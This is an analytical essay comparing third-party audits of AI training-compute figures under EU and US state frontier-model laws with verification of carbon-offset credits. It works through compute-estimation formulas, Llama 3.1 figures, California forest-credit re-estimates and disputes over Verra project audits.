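To certify that a developer's compute figure is within 30% of the truth, an auditor needs a second figure. It could come from the records of every job that ran on the chips or from an independent measurement, and the auditor would have to classify the operations under the guidelines. The second figure also has to be fairly precise. Suppose the developer reports 1.0 unit of compute and the auditor estimates 1.2, give or take 20%. The truth could lie between 0.96 and 1.44, and the upper limit is 1.3, so the auditor can't say whether the developer's figure is acceptable. With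 that much uncertainty, the auditor could confirm the figure only if their own estimate fell between about 0.88 and 1.08.

Under the present wording, I expect auditors to check only the documents or the developer's judgement. Such audits are cheaper, and the clause gives auditors a reason not to go further. Even if an auditor proved that the true total was 56% above the reported one, as in the hypothetical case, that would not prove that the developer failed to use its best judgement.

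### What the US state laws cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their structure. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), compares the three. All apply to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, though New York also requires the compute to have cost more than $100 million. Each also has a category of large developers, with annual revenues above $500 million.

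California and New York do not require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out, but Illinois does. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Each large developer must hire an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

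Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor tests compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That wording comes from the version the Senate passed, which appears to have become law unchanged, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments. Section 10 covers the developer's safety framework, its public reports on new models, its summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements about risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them and is narrower than some summaries suggest.

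Lawyers have described the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini refers to the Act's AI framework requirements, which is closer to the text because the clause that creates the audit says "this Section". The broader reading has some support in Section 17, which allows developers to comply through an equivalent federal law and describes that law's audits as covering incident reporting, with requirements at least as strict as the Illinois ones. The drafters may therefore have thought that their own audit covered incident reporting too.

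The auditor will mostly check the developer's own framework. In it, the developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks and how it secures unreleased weights. The developer must then comply with the framework. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

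Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that the processes work as intended. This is an improvement, because an auditor could discover that a developer promised to test a model before release and never did. But the audit still tests procedural conformity, and the developer writes much of the procedure. A developer that set its danger threshold far too high and followed it could get a clean report. Carbon developers at least have to use a methodology that a registry has approved.

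The Act partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. It must provide all the materials that the audit reasonably requires, though it can restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Developers that break the rules face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

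The Act uses the figure of 10^26 only to define a frontier model and does not require developers to report their compute. The public reports on new models cover matters such as release dates, intended uses and risk assessments. The disclosure statements that large developers file with the state cover addresses, owners and contacts. The definition includes compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. It does not mention synthetic data or provide a margin of error or a method for estimating compute.

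An audit could still involve compute indirectly. A developer has to publish a report for each new frontier model, so an auditor checking that it had published them all would need to know which models used more than 10^26 operations in training, and could ask for training records to find out. But the Act doesn't instruct auditors to do this. The check would also miss a developer that wrongly claimed to have no frontier models, because only frontier developers need an auditor.

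### Audits that do not exist yet

None of these laws requires an independent audit of reported FLOP. The EU requires developers that cross its threshold to report a figure, and the Commission decides whether to check it. California and New York require no audit. Illinois will require one starting in 2028, but there will be no compute figure for the auditor to test. This conclusion doesn't cover two other California measures from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which need separate examination.

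The comparison with carbon credits is therefore a forecast about audits that do not yet exist. Researchers can compare years of carbon verifiers' work with independent estimates, but there is no known case of a compute auditor approving a false figure. The forecast may also be wrong about who would do the checking, because the Commission can already appoint its own experts and might never give the job to firms that developers choose and pay.

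## Independent re-estimates of verified carbon credits

Researchers have tested carbon verification by re-estimating what verified projects achieved and comparing the results with the credits issued. They usually accept the developer's measurements of the project itself but replace the baseline. Some recalculate the baseline from data that match the project better, and others use what happened on similar land without a project. The results are still estimates, but they can show how much the original figure depended on the choice of baseline.

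### How California awards forest credits

California's programme has more official oversight than the voluntary market. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's climate regulator, adopted the methodology, which it calls a protocol. Developers must have a third party verify their carbon measurements, and CARB checks each application before issuing credits. Oil refineries and other polluters can use the credits to meet part of their legal obligations, so a credit that represents no carbon savings lets them emit an extra tonne.

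Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, studied projects whose owners promise to keep more carbon in their trees than they would have kept without the credits. Most of the credits come at the start, and the calculation works roughly like this:

1. Surveyors measure the trees, and the developer works out how much carbon dioxide the forest stores per acre.
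2. The developer models how the owner might log the forest over the next 100 years without credits, and takes the average amount of carbon left standing.
3. That average may not fall below "common practice", the Board's figure for the average carbon in forests of that type and region.
4. The owner receives credits for the difference between the measured carbon and the modelled average, after some adjustments.

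A lower modelled average earns the owner more credits, so developers have a reason to model as much logging as the rules allow. In 89% of the projects, the modelled average was within 5% of the Board's regional figure. One project's paperwork describes the optimisation technique the developer used to get as close to that figure as possible. So in practice, the regional figure largely determines how many credits a forest earns.

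The Board calculates that figure from US Forest Service survey plots, grouping them into large regions and a few broad forest types. In the Southern Cascades region, which has more projects than any other, the protocol combines three areas with very different forests. Its regional average for mixed conifers is 121.8 tonnes per acre.

| Part of the Southern Cascades | Average for mixed conifers (tonnes per acre) | Difference from the protocol's figure |
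|---|---|---|
| Wetter western edge | 150.5 | +28.7 |
| Second area | 120.6 | −1.2 |
| Third area | 100.6 | −21.2 |

A landowner on the western edge whose forest holds an average amount of carbon for that area can therefore earn about 28.7 credits per acre, before deductions, for maintaining that amount, or 287,000 credits on 10,000 acres. The Board has said that combining areas in this way changes the regional average by no more than 10%, but here the combined figure is 19% below the western average.

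The border with the neighbouring coastal region has a similar effect. The coastal average is 205 tonnes per acre, although the forests on either side are nearly identical in many places. *The Climate Solution Actually Adding Millions of Tons of CO2*, a joint investigation by ProPublica and MIT Technology Review, calculates that a 10,000-acre forest holding 200 tonnes per acre would earn nothing on the coastal side and 624,000 credits on the inland side.

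When credits are based on an average, forests that benefit from it are more likely to enter the programme, because owners choose whether to join and developers choose where to look for them. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can inflate the total number of credits. In the Southern Cascades, for example, most of the projects are on the western edge. If owners joined at random, some would receive too many credits and others too few, so the total needn't be inflated.

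A formula for training compute could have the same problem even if it were accurate on average. If it undercounted operations for certain model designs, developers near a threshold would have a reason to prefer those designs. Where the rules allow several methods, as in the EU, developers could also pick the one that gives the lowest figure.

### What the recalculation found

Badgley and colleagues looked at the 74 projects of this kind that had received credits by September 2020. They had enough data to recalculate the initial credits for 65 of them. Those 65 projects had initially received 102.1 million credits, about half of all the credits California had issued for any kind of project.

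The researchers first applied the protocol's own equation to the data in the developers' paperwork. The results matched the Board's record of issued credits almost exactly, so the arithmetic was sound. They then changed only the comparison group, keeping the Board's regions but comparing each project with survey plots that had a similar mix of tree species. They assumed that developers would again have modelled logging down to the new average.

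With the new averages, the projects would have earned 30.0 million fewer credits, or 29.4% of the total (90% confidence interval: 20.5 million to 38.6 million). Some projects had a much larger share of excess credits. In one Southern Cascades project, about half the credits were excess. Its forest was mostly tanoak and Douglas fir, which store a lot of carbon, but the protocol compared it with an average that included the much sparser ponderosa pine.

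This is unusually clear evidence of method error. The researchers used the developers' tree measurements and the Board's equation, so neither false data nor bad arithmetic can explain the gap. For the same reason, the study did not test the verifiers' work, and its result would have been much the same whether they had measured every tree carefully or measured none.

A project in New Mexico shows how little a verifier could have done about the regional figures. The programme's designers set the average for that part of the state at zero because the Forest Service had no data for it at the time. A member of the Board's staff publicly pointed out the gap in October 2014. About a year later, two weeks before corrected figures took effect, a developer filed the paperwork for a large project there. It earned 4.4 million initial credits, and Badgley and colleagues estimated that all of them were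 excess. The Board told ProPublica that the project had met every requirement in force at the time, and that the new data didn't make the old figures "invalid or erroneous". A verifier checking the regional average would have found zero and confirmed that the developer had used it correctly.

The confidence interval covers only the sampling error in the Forest Service data, not the possibility that tree species are the wrong basis for comparison or that the researchers' software put a project in the wrong forest type. For instance, in the recalculation, several projects on the northern coast appear to have received too few credits because tanoak is common there. But tanoak often takes over after loggers remove the redwoods and Douglas firs, which may grow back. The researchers acknowledge that allowing for this would reduce the apparent under-crediting, which would make the programme's net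 excess larger.

The 30 million is also not an estimate of the gap between the credits and the real carbon savings, because the researchers assumed that every owner would have logged down to the average and did not examine leakage or whether the carbon would stay in the forest. The true excess is larger if many owners would have logged less than that, and it could be smaller if some would have logged past the average, which the protocol doesn't let them claim.

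### The Board's reply

The Board rejected the findings in a letter, which ProPublica answered point by point in *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations. We Respond*. The Board said that it had developed the protocol through a long public process, that the courts had upheld its definition of additionality, and that the researchers had substituted their own. It also wrote that credits issued to projects meeting the protocol's requirements represent real and additional reductions.

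That last claim treats procedural conformity as proof of ground truth. If any carbon above the Board's baseline counts as additional, no evidence about forests could show that the baseline was too low. California's own rules seem to require more. Baselines must be a conservative estimate of business as usual, and CARB (2021) defines "real" reductions partly by whether the methods used to quantify them are appropriate and accurate.

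The argument about additionality is also largely irrelevant to the study's point, because the researchers assumed that every project was additional. A spokesperson for the Board did not address the calculations and said the Board had not had enough time to analyse the study.

The Pacific Forest Trust, a conservation group, helped create the early programme and took part in it. Its co-founder Constance Best told ProPublica that the regions are large so that each average draws on enough survey plots, and objected that the researchers' narrower comparisons use fewer. CarbonPlan, the non-profit that led the study, replied that its range of results accounts for the uncertainty from using fewer plots and that matching species makes the averages more accurate.

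CarbonPlan has the better argument for the programme as a whole. A larger sample makes an average more precise, but it doesn't correct the average if the plots come from the wrong forests. Best's objection is stronger for individual projects in places with few plots. For a Sitka spruce forest in Alaska, the central estimate is that 13.4% of the credits were excess, but the interval runs from −8.4% to 36.7%, so the estimate is too uncertain to show that the project received too many credits.

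California has since changed the programme. Section 38562.3 of the California Health and Safety Code requires CARB to update its offset protocols to reflect the best available science by 1 January 2029, and CARB (2026) planned a workshop for summer 2026 to begin updating them. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of New Updates to Cap And Invest* (2026), the state also now removes one emission permit from the following year's supply for each credit a polluter uses. This should limit the damage from inaccurate credits, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

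### Forests that nobody planned to log

A project run by the Massachusetts Audubon Society, a conservation charity, shows why it matters whether owners would have logged their forests without credits. ProPublica and MIT Technology Review investigated the project in 2021. Temple reported in *This nonprofit promised to preserve wildlife* that the society told California in 2015 it could heavily log 9,700 acres of its forest. It received more than 600,000 credits for promising not to, and earned about $6 million from selling them. Its modelled logging came within 0.2% of the regional average, but its own planning documents said most of the area had been under conservation for many years.

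The Board's rules required only that the logging be legal, financially feasible and no heavier than was typical for the region, whatever the owner intended. A spokesperson said it would be unrealistic to expect regulators "to essentially read the mind of each project developer". This worry is reasonable, because earlier programmes that tried to establish each owner's intentions issued far too many credits when the claims proved so hard to check.

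California's solution was to ask what an owner could have done, which a verifier can check against logging laws, timber prices and a table of averages. But the number of tonnes saved depends on what the owner would have done.

The recalculation by Badgley and colleagues does not account for owners who would not have logged anyway. Suppose that a forest on the western edge of the Southern Cascades holds 170 tonnes per acre. The protocol would award about 48 credits per acre before deductions, and using the local average as the baseline would reduce that to about 20. If the owner was never going to log, the correct number is zero, because the project has saved no carbon.

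Tom Lautzenheiser, a scientist at Mass Audubon, did not directly answer when asked whether the society had intended to log that heavily. He said the society was confident of the climate benefit because the project met all of California's additionality requirements. Mass Audubon said in its *Statement in Response to Article Critical of Our Carbon Offset Project* (2021) that it had taken part in good faith. CarbonPlan did not accuse anyone of breaking the rules.

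One owner who was unlikely to log doesn't prove that the whole programme failed. A 2017 study co-written by Stanford professor Chris Field found that owners were logging at or before the start of about 64% of the 39 projects it examined, and concluded that the programme was reducing emissions on balance. Some owners probably did log less because of the credits, but this doesn't show that they cut logging by the full credited amount.

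### Results across many projects

The problem extends beyond California. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues (2024) combined earlier studies that used experiments or rigorous observation. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits issued to the projects studied represented real emission reductions. The share was 11% for efficient cookstoves, 25% for preventing deforestation and 68% for destroying HFC-23, a potent industrial greenhouse gas. They found no statistically significant reductions from wind power or from improved forest management, the type of project California credits.

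The analysis covers almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued by then. Probst and colleagues drew on 14 studies of 2,346 carbon projects and 51 studies of similar activities that had not issued credits, so part of the evidence is indirect. The 16% figure can't be extended to the other four-fifths of credits, because researchers may have studied the kinds of projects they already suspected. Unlike the California study, the analysis also doesn't separate bad methods from false data or poor auditing.

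### Verra's objection to the comparisons

Many re-estimates of projects to reduce deforestation use a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas that researchers choose to resemble the project area before the project began. If the project area then loses less forest than the control, they attribute the difference to the project. West and colleagues used this method in a 2020 study of projects in the Brazilian Amazon and a 2023 paper in *Science*, and both studies cast doubt on large numbers of credits.

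Verra objected that such comparisons ignore the local causes of deforestation and misrepresent what the project areas were like beforehand. In a technical review, it called the conclusions "patently unreliable", partly because the controls relied on a few superficial physical characteristics. In its *Response to New West et al. Study in Science Magazine* (2023), Verra added that the *Science* paper analysed only 24 of the 93 deforestation projects then in its registry. This limited coverage is a good reason not to apply the results to the other 69 projects, but it isn't evidence that the results for the 24 are wrong.

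West and colleagues had already conceded part of the main objection. According to a summary by ClimatePartner, a company that sells climate services, their 2020 paper acknowledges that the controls don't match the projects perfectly and may omit some causes of deforestation. They therefore have to argue that an imperfect comparison is still better than the developer's baseline. This argument has some merit, because a developer who predicts deforestation from a reference region can also miss local causes, and profits from a high prediction. But Verra also has a point, because a developer or verifier who visits the forest may know about a planned road that doesn't appear in the researchers' data.

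The choice of comparison can change a re-estimate's result. ClimatePartner notes in its summary of the 2023 paper that Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found significant reductions in deforestation on average. In December 2023, Edward Mitchard and other scientists asked *Science* to retract the paper or make major revisions, as Donofrio (2023) announced in *Top scientists issue rebuttal to West et al paper*. They argued that the paper had used unsuitable deforestation data to measure losses and choose controls. Calyx Global, a carbon ratings firm, cautioned in its commentary *The REDD controversy* that the rebuttal had not yet passed peer review.

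Better satellite data could show how much forest a project and its control lost, but not whether the control shows what would have happened in the project area without the project. This dispute affects the California result less because that result doesn't depend on predicting what any owner would have done. It shows that the Board compared many forests with averages that included very different forests, and that this alone could account for nearly a third of the credits.

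## How closely compute estimates match the operations performed

Re-estimates of forest credits depend on a guess about how many trees would have been lost without the project. Estimating training compute requires no such guess, so two competent estimates of the same training run should agree much more closely. They usually do, but the differences still often exceed the 30% error that the EU's guidelines allow.

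### Where the two formulas come from

The architecture-based estimate starts from what a language model does with a token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most of the work consists of multiplying the numbers that represent the token by the model's parameters. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to reduce the error in that prediction. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition to pass the error back to the previous layer, and the same again to work out how the parameter itself should change. That makes four more FLOP, and six in total:

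C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A developer who entered the size of the dataset instead would understate C by a factor of 164.

The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

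C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is their utilisation. H depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers, so using the 8-bit figure for a 16-bit training run doubles the estimate.

Utilisation (U) is the hardest input to determine. Erben and colleagues estimate it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Monitoring software often reports "utilisation" as the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% even when the arithmetic runs at 40% of peak speed. Using that figure for U could more than double the compute estimate.

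### When six is the wrong number

The factor of six leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones in its context (the text it can take into account at once). This work grows with the length of the context. If we count only comparisons with earlier tokens, then in a standard language model attention adds roughly this fraction to 6 × P × D:

context length ÷ (12 × width)

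The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% to the simple formula's count with a context of 8,192 tokens and 67% with a context of 131,072. The formula would miss 40% of the operations in a training run that used only the longer context.

The formula is reliable only if the model's width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. The condition in the European Commission's guidelines uses the number of *parameters* instead of the width, which looks like a mistake. Llama has 405 billion parameters, and a twelfth of a 131,072-token context is about 11,000, so the model easily meets the written condition even though the formula is badly wrong at that length. An auditor who checked only that condition would approve the estimate.

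Errors are larger for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the correct calculation gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters gives 5.4 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "some dense" models, meaning ones that use every parameter for every token.

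The factor also falls from six to four for parameters that developers hold fixed while training another part of the model, because the training run doesn't calculate updates for them. Meta did this when it trained Llama to handle images.

The formula can also miss work that happens before training on a token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) describes generating between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt and keeping the best for fine-tuning. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two FLOP per parameter, so generating 30 equally long answers takes 60 FLOP per parameter for each token of the chosen answer, compared with six for training on it. Such work was probably a tiny part of Llama's total compute, but it was most of the total for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about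 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11.

### One model, two estimates

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published the inputs to both formulas. The Llama Team's paper reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and utilisation of 38% to 43%. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's model card, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At full speed, the GPUs would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

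| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Architecture-based: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Architecture-based, allowing for attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10^25 |

Meta reports the first figure. Erben and colleagues calculated the second, which accounts for the roughly 800 billion tokens Meta used to train the model on longer contexts. The two differ by about 6% because those tokens were a small part of the total.

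Lost time could explain most of the rest. The utilisation figures describe how fast the chips worked in each stage of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, mostly from faulty hardware, though Meta says useful training took more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the chip-hours include the lost time, the hardware-based estimates could be up to 10% too high. Taking 10% off the estimate for 41% utilisation, which Meta achieved with the full 16,384 chips, leaves about 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed architecture-based figure.

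That match is partly luck. The model card defines the hours only as the total GPU time required for training, so they may include fine-tuning, which the count of 15.6 trillion tokens excludes. If Meta had already averaged the interruptions into its utilisation figures, the 10% correction would deduct them twice. Still, knowing more about the run nearly closes the 10% to 25% gap between the simple estimates, which suggests that an auditor with the full logs could estimate compute much more accurately than an outsider.

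The estimate that assumes 50% utilization is too high because Meta's chips ran below that level. The European Commission used 50% in an example about a much smaller model. If auditors adopted it as a standard value, they would overstate Llama's compute by about a third.

Even for a single sequence of text, compute estimates differ by source. NVIDIA's figure for this model is 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per sequence. If the sequence is 8,192 tokens long, as in NVIDIA's worked example, that is 9% above 6 × P × D, whereas the attention formula adds only 4%. NVIDIA seems to have included the comparisons between each token and later ones, which a language model has to ignore because they would reveal the token it is predicting. Whether a chip performs those operations depends on the software.

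Recalculating deleted activations can make a bigger difference. Meta avoided this for most of Llama's training, but Google did it when training PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model. *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives PaLM's utilisation as 57.8% counting everything the chips did and 46.2% counting only what the model needed, and attributes the gap to this recalculation and to communication between two groups of chips. Using the first figure would make the compute estimate 25% higher than using the second. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a training-time formula from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software that has an 8 where the usual formula has a 6, because it includes a second forward pass. Both formulas are correct for the operations they include, but the EU's guidelines let developers leave out the second pass.

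### Twenty-three models

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in the research organisation Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate both estimates. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The study also cites a 2022 finding by Sevilla and colleagues that the methods differ by at most a factor of two.

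I doubt that the maximum ratio of 2 holds for all 23 models. If the ratio always divides the larger estimate by the smaller, a maximum of 2 and an average of 1.4 would limit the standard deviation to about 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.68, so at least one ratio would have to be above 2. The estimates correlate strongly (R² = 0.897), but the error for any single model could still be large, especially if the models vary widely in size.

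Two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 can both be within the EU's 30% margin. If one method gives 1.0 and the other 1.4, both are acceptable as long as the true value is between 0.98 and 1.3. If the estimates differ by more than a factor of 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.86, no true value is within 30% of both, so at least one must be wrong by more than the guidelines allow.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use an average. The average is less sensitive to a mistake in one estimate, but it doesn't help if both leave out the same operations. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10^25, which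 are on opposite sides of the EU threshold.

### A check that allows a factor of ten

Erben and colleagues also propose that regulators compare the two estimates to check whether the developer is telling the truth. They would treat an implausible gap, of more than a factor of ten, as evidence of non-compliance. A conflict with other information from the developer would count too, and a smaller but significant gap could lead the regulator to look more closely. Here is how the tenfold limit would work for an invented model whose true total is 1.8 × 10^25:

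| What the developer does | Hardware-based estimate | Architecture-based estimate | Gap | Above ten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters hours instead of seconds | 5 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3,600 times | Yes |
| Counts all parameters when only 1 in 15 is active | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 15 times | Yes |
| Reports half the chip-hours | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2 times | No |
| Reports half the chip-hours and half the tokens | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | None | No |

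The check catches the two blunders but not the two misreports that could help a developer stay under the threshold. A limit of 1.86 would also catch the third case, but judging by the 23 models, it would flag some honest developers too. That seems acceptable if the consequence is a request for better records rather than a fine.

No limit would catch the fourth case. Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison can't detect fraud, because the regulator would be checking a developer's claims against its other claims. They also note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, which makes it harder to call a moderate gap fraudulent.

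A developer could report its chip-hours truthfully and still lower the compute estimate by claiming that the chips ran slowly, since any utilisation from 20% to 60% is plausible. Claiming 20% wouldn't have brought Meta's Llama below the EU threshold, because its chip-hours at that utilisation still come to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. But if a developer had used a third as many chip-hours at Meta's speed, the same claim would cut its estimate from about 1.5 × 10^25 to 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold.

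### Why the two figures are not independent

Two witnesses are better than one only if they didn't agree on their story beforehand. The two compute estimates usually come from the same company, and often one comes out of the other, because of how developers calculate utilisation. As *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* sets out, they measure how many tokens the system processes per second and compare that with the number it could process at peak speed. In symbols:

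U = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (N × H)

Substituting this into the hardware formula gives:

N × L × H × U = L × tokens per second × FLOP per token

The number of chips and their peak speed cancel out. The training time multiplied by the tokens per second is D, the number of training tokens, and the FLOP per token is about 6 × P, where P is the number of parameters. So the "hardware-based" estimate is 6 × P × D again.

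Information about the chips adds little to a compute estimate, as Meta's earlier LLaMA 65B shows. Meta reported processing 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 chips for about 21 days, which comes to 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of the dataset. Multiplying that total by the FLOP per token gives the architecture-based estimate, regardless of which chips were used.

A false input can therefore affect both estimates. If a developer reports half the model's true parameter count, the calculated utilisation also halves, and the two estimates still agree. When they disagree, as they do for Llama, the cause may be lost time, rounding or utilisation measured during only part of the run, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of whether the developer was honest.

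Hardware-based estimates act as a ceiling on compute only if somebody measures utilisation by something other than token throughput, such as a count of operations on the chip. Erben and colleagues expect a ceiling because chips record all the work they do, whatever technique the developer uses. That is true of chip-hours multiplied by peak speed. But the study defines utilisation by token throughput, and multiplying by that figure removes any work that the developer's formula for the model left out. This weakens one of the reasons for using both methods.

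Under the study's proposal, developers could also submit averages for the whole cluster instead of logs for each chip. This is understandable, because with 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes and the logs would be enormous. But three or four averages are much easier to adjust until they agree than millions of log entries, and the auditor has less to check them against. A forest verifier has much the same problem when comparing a monitoring report with the project developer's own supporting files.

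### Whether there is a true count

Erben and colleagues stress that neither method gives "the factually correct amount of compute". They note that the chips' driver settings, instruction sets and the way software optimises the code can all affect the final calculation. These are good reasons to expect a formula to be somewhat wrong, but a correct amount still exists, because the chips carried out a particular number of operations even if nobody recorded it.

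Even an accurate meter would not show which operations the total should include. When a fault forces a training run to restart from its last saved copy, the chips repeat the lost steps, and only the second attempt contributes to the finished model. The EU's general rule covers compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so it would seem to exclude the first attempt, though the guidelines don't mention this case.

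Uncertainty about which operations to count can be much larger than uncertainty about how many the chips performed. Suppose a developer trains ten models with exactly 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines tell developers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build into a new model, which appears to give 10^26 FLOP.

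Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a type of model that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, and suggest that the factor of six could fall as low as 0.16. They get this figure by dividing six by the energy saving, which confuses energy use with the number of operations. The Commission wants developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, but it doesn't say whether operations this simple are "floating-point" at all. It would need to decide that before anyone could say whether 0.16 was accurate.

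I think training compute has a ground truth, but only relative to a rule defining which operations count. Some missing details, such as how to treat repeated steps, would be easy to add, but exclusions that depend on the developer's purpose will stay difficult. Within those limits, there is a correct count of the listed operations for an auditor to look for. More detailed rules wouldn't create a ground truth for a forest baseline, which can't be observed.

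### How much accuracy a threshold needs

Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size matter little, because compute thresholds are set by order of magnitude. The EU uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose and 10^25 as the threshold for systemic risk, while the US state laws use 10^26. In the study's example, overestimating a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP as 4 × 10^25 leaves the model in the same class.

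Rough estimates are enough for models far from a threshold. Every estimate in the Llama table puts the model above the EU threshold and below the American one. Compute is also only a rough guide to ability. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP isn't noticeably more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10^25, so it would be odd to spend a lot of money telling them apart for safety alone.

But if the example had started at 0.7 × 10^25, the same doubling would have put the model over the threshold. The legal duties to assess and reduce systemic risks are all or nothing. How many models this affects depends on how many are near the threshold. As an illustration, if the models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as many would lie between 1 and 2 × 10^25 as between 2 and 4 × 10^25.

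| Every developer understates compute by a factor of | Share of these models that drop below 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 11% |
| 1.4 | 15% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 10 | All |

Another way to judge an error is by the delay it causes. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, estimates that are too low by a factor of 1.3 would cross a threshold about two months late, and estimates that are too low by a factor of ten would cross it about a year and a half late. A regulator could reasonably accept the first delay and still want a check that detects errors much smaller than tenfold.

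The accuracy an auditor needs depends on how close the reported figure is to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a developer reports 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total would have to be five times the reported figure to reach the threshold, and rough records of chips and hours may be enough to rule that out. If it reports 9 × 10^24, a true total only 11% higher would reach the threshold, so the auditor would need detailed logs and a clear rule about what to count.

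## Audit records, failed projects and interviews with auditors

Detailed logs help only if an auditor asks for them and can tell whether they are genuine. Evidence on whether auditors do this has to come from audits that went wrong and from auditors' own descriptions of their work, because rules and formulas can't show it.

### Ninety-five projects chosen because they failed

Giles and Coglianese's dispute with the verifiers' association, IAVVB, began with their study of failed projects. *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025), a shortened reprint of their *Science* editorial, covers 95 Verra projects that the registry or peer-reviewed research had already found to have claimed far too many credits. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice or distributed efficient cookstoves. Giles and Coglianese looked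 up who had audited them and found that 21 of the 33 verifiers on Verra's approved list at the end of 2024 had carried out at least one of the audits. Their reply in REDD-Monitor gives the total as 305 audits, or about three per project.

Sampling only failed projects suited the study's question, which was whether a few careless firms were to blame. If two firms had signed off on all 95 projects, Verra could have removed those firms and left the rest of the system alone. The sample can't show how often audits fail, because every project in it had passed an audit and later turned out to be over-credited.

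IAVVB criticized the study for "misrepresentation through selective sampling". The researchers replied that their report had explicitly stated that the sample wasn't meant to be representative, which is a good answer. The study found that about two-thirds of all Verra's approved auditors had worked on at least one of the projects. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) misreports this as two-thirds of the auditors who worked on these projects missing the flaws.

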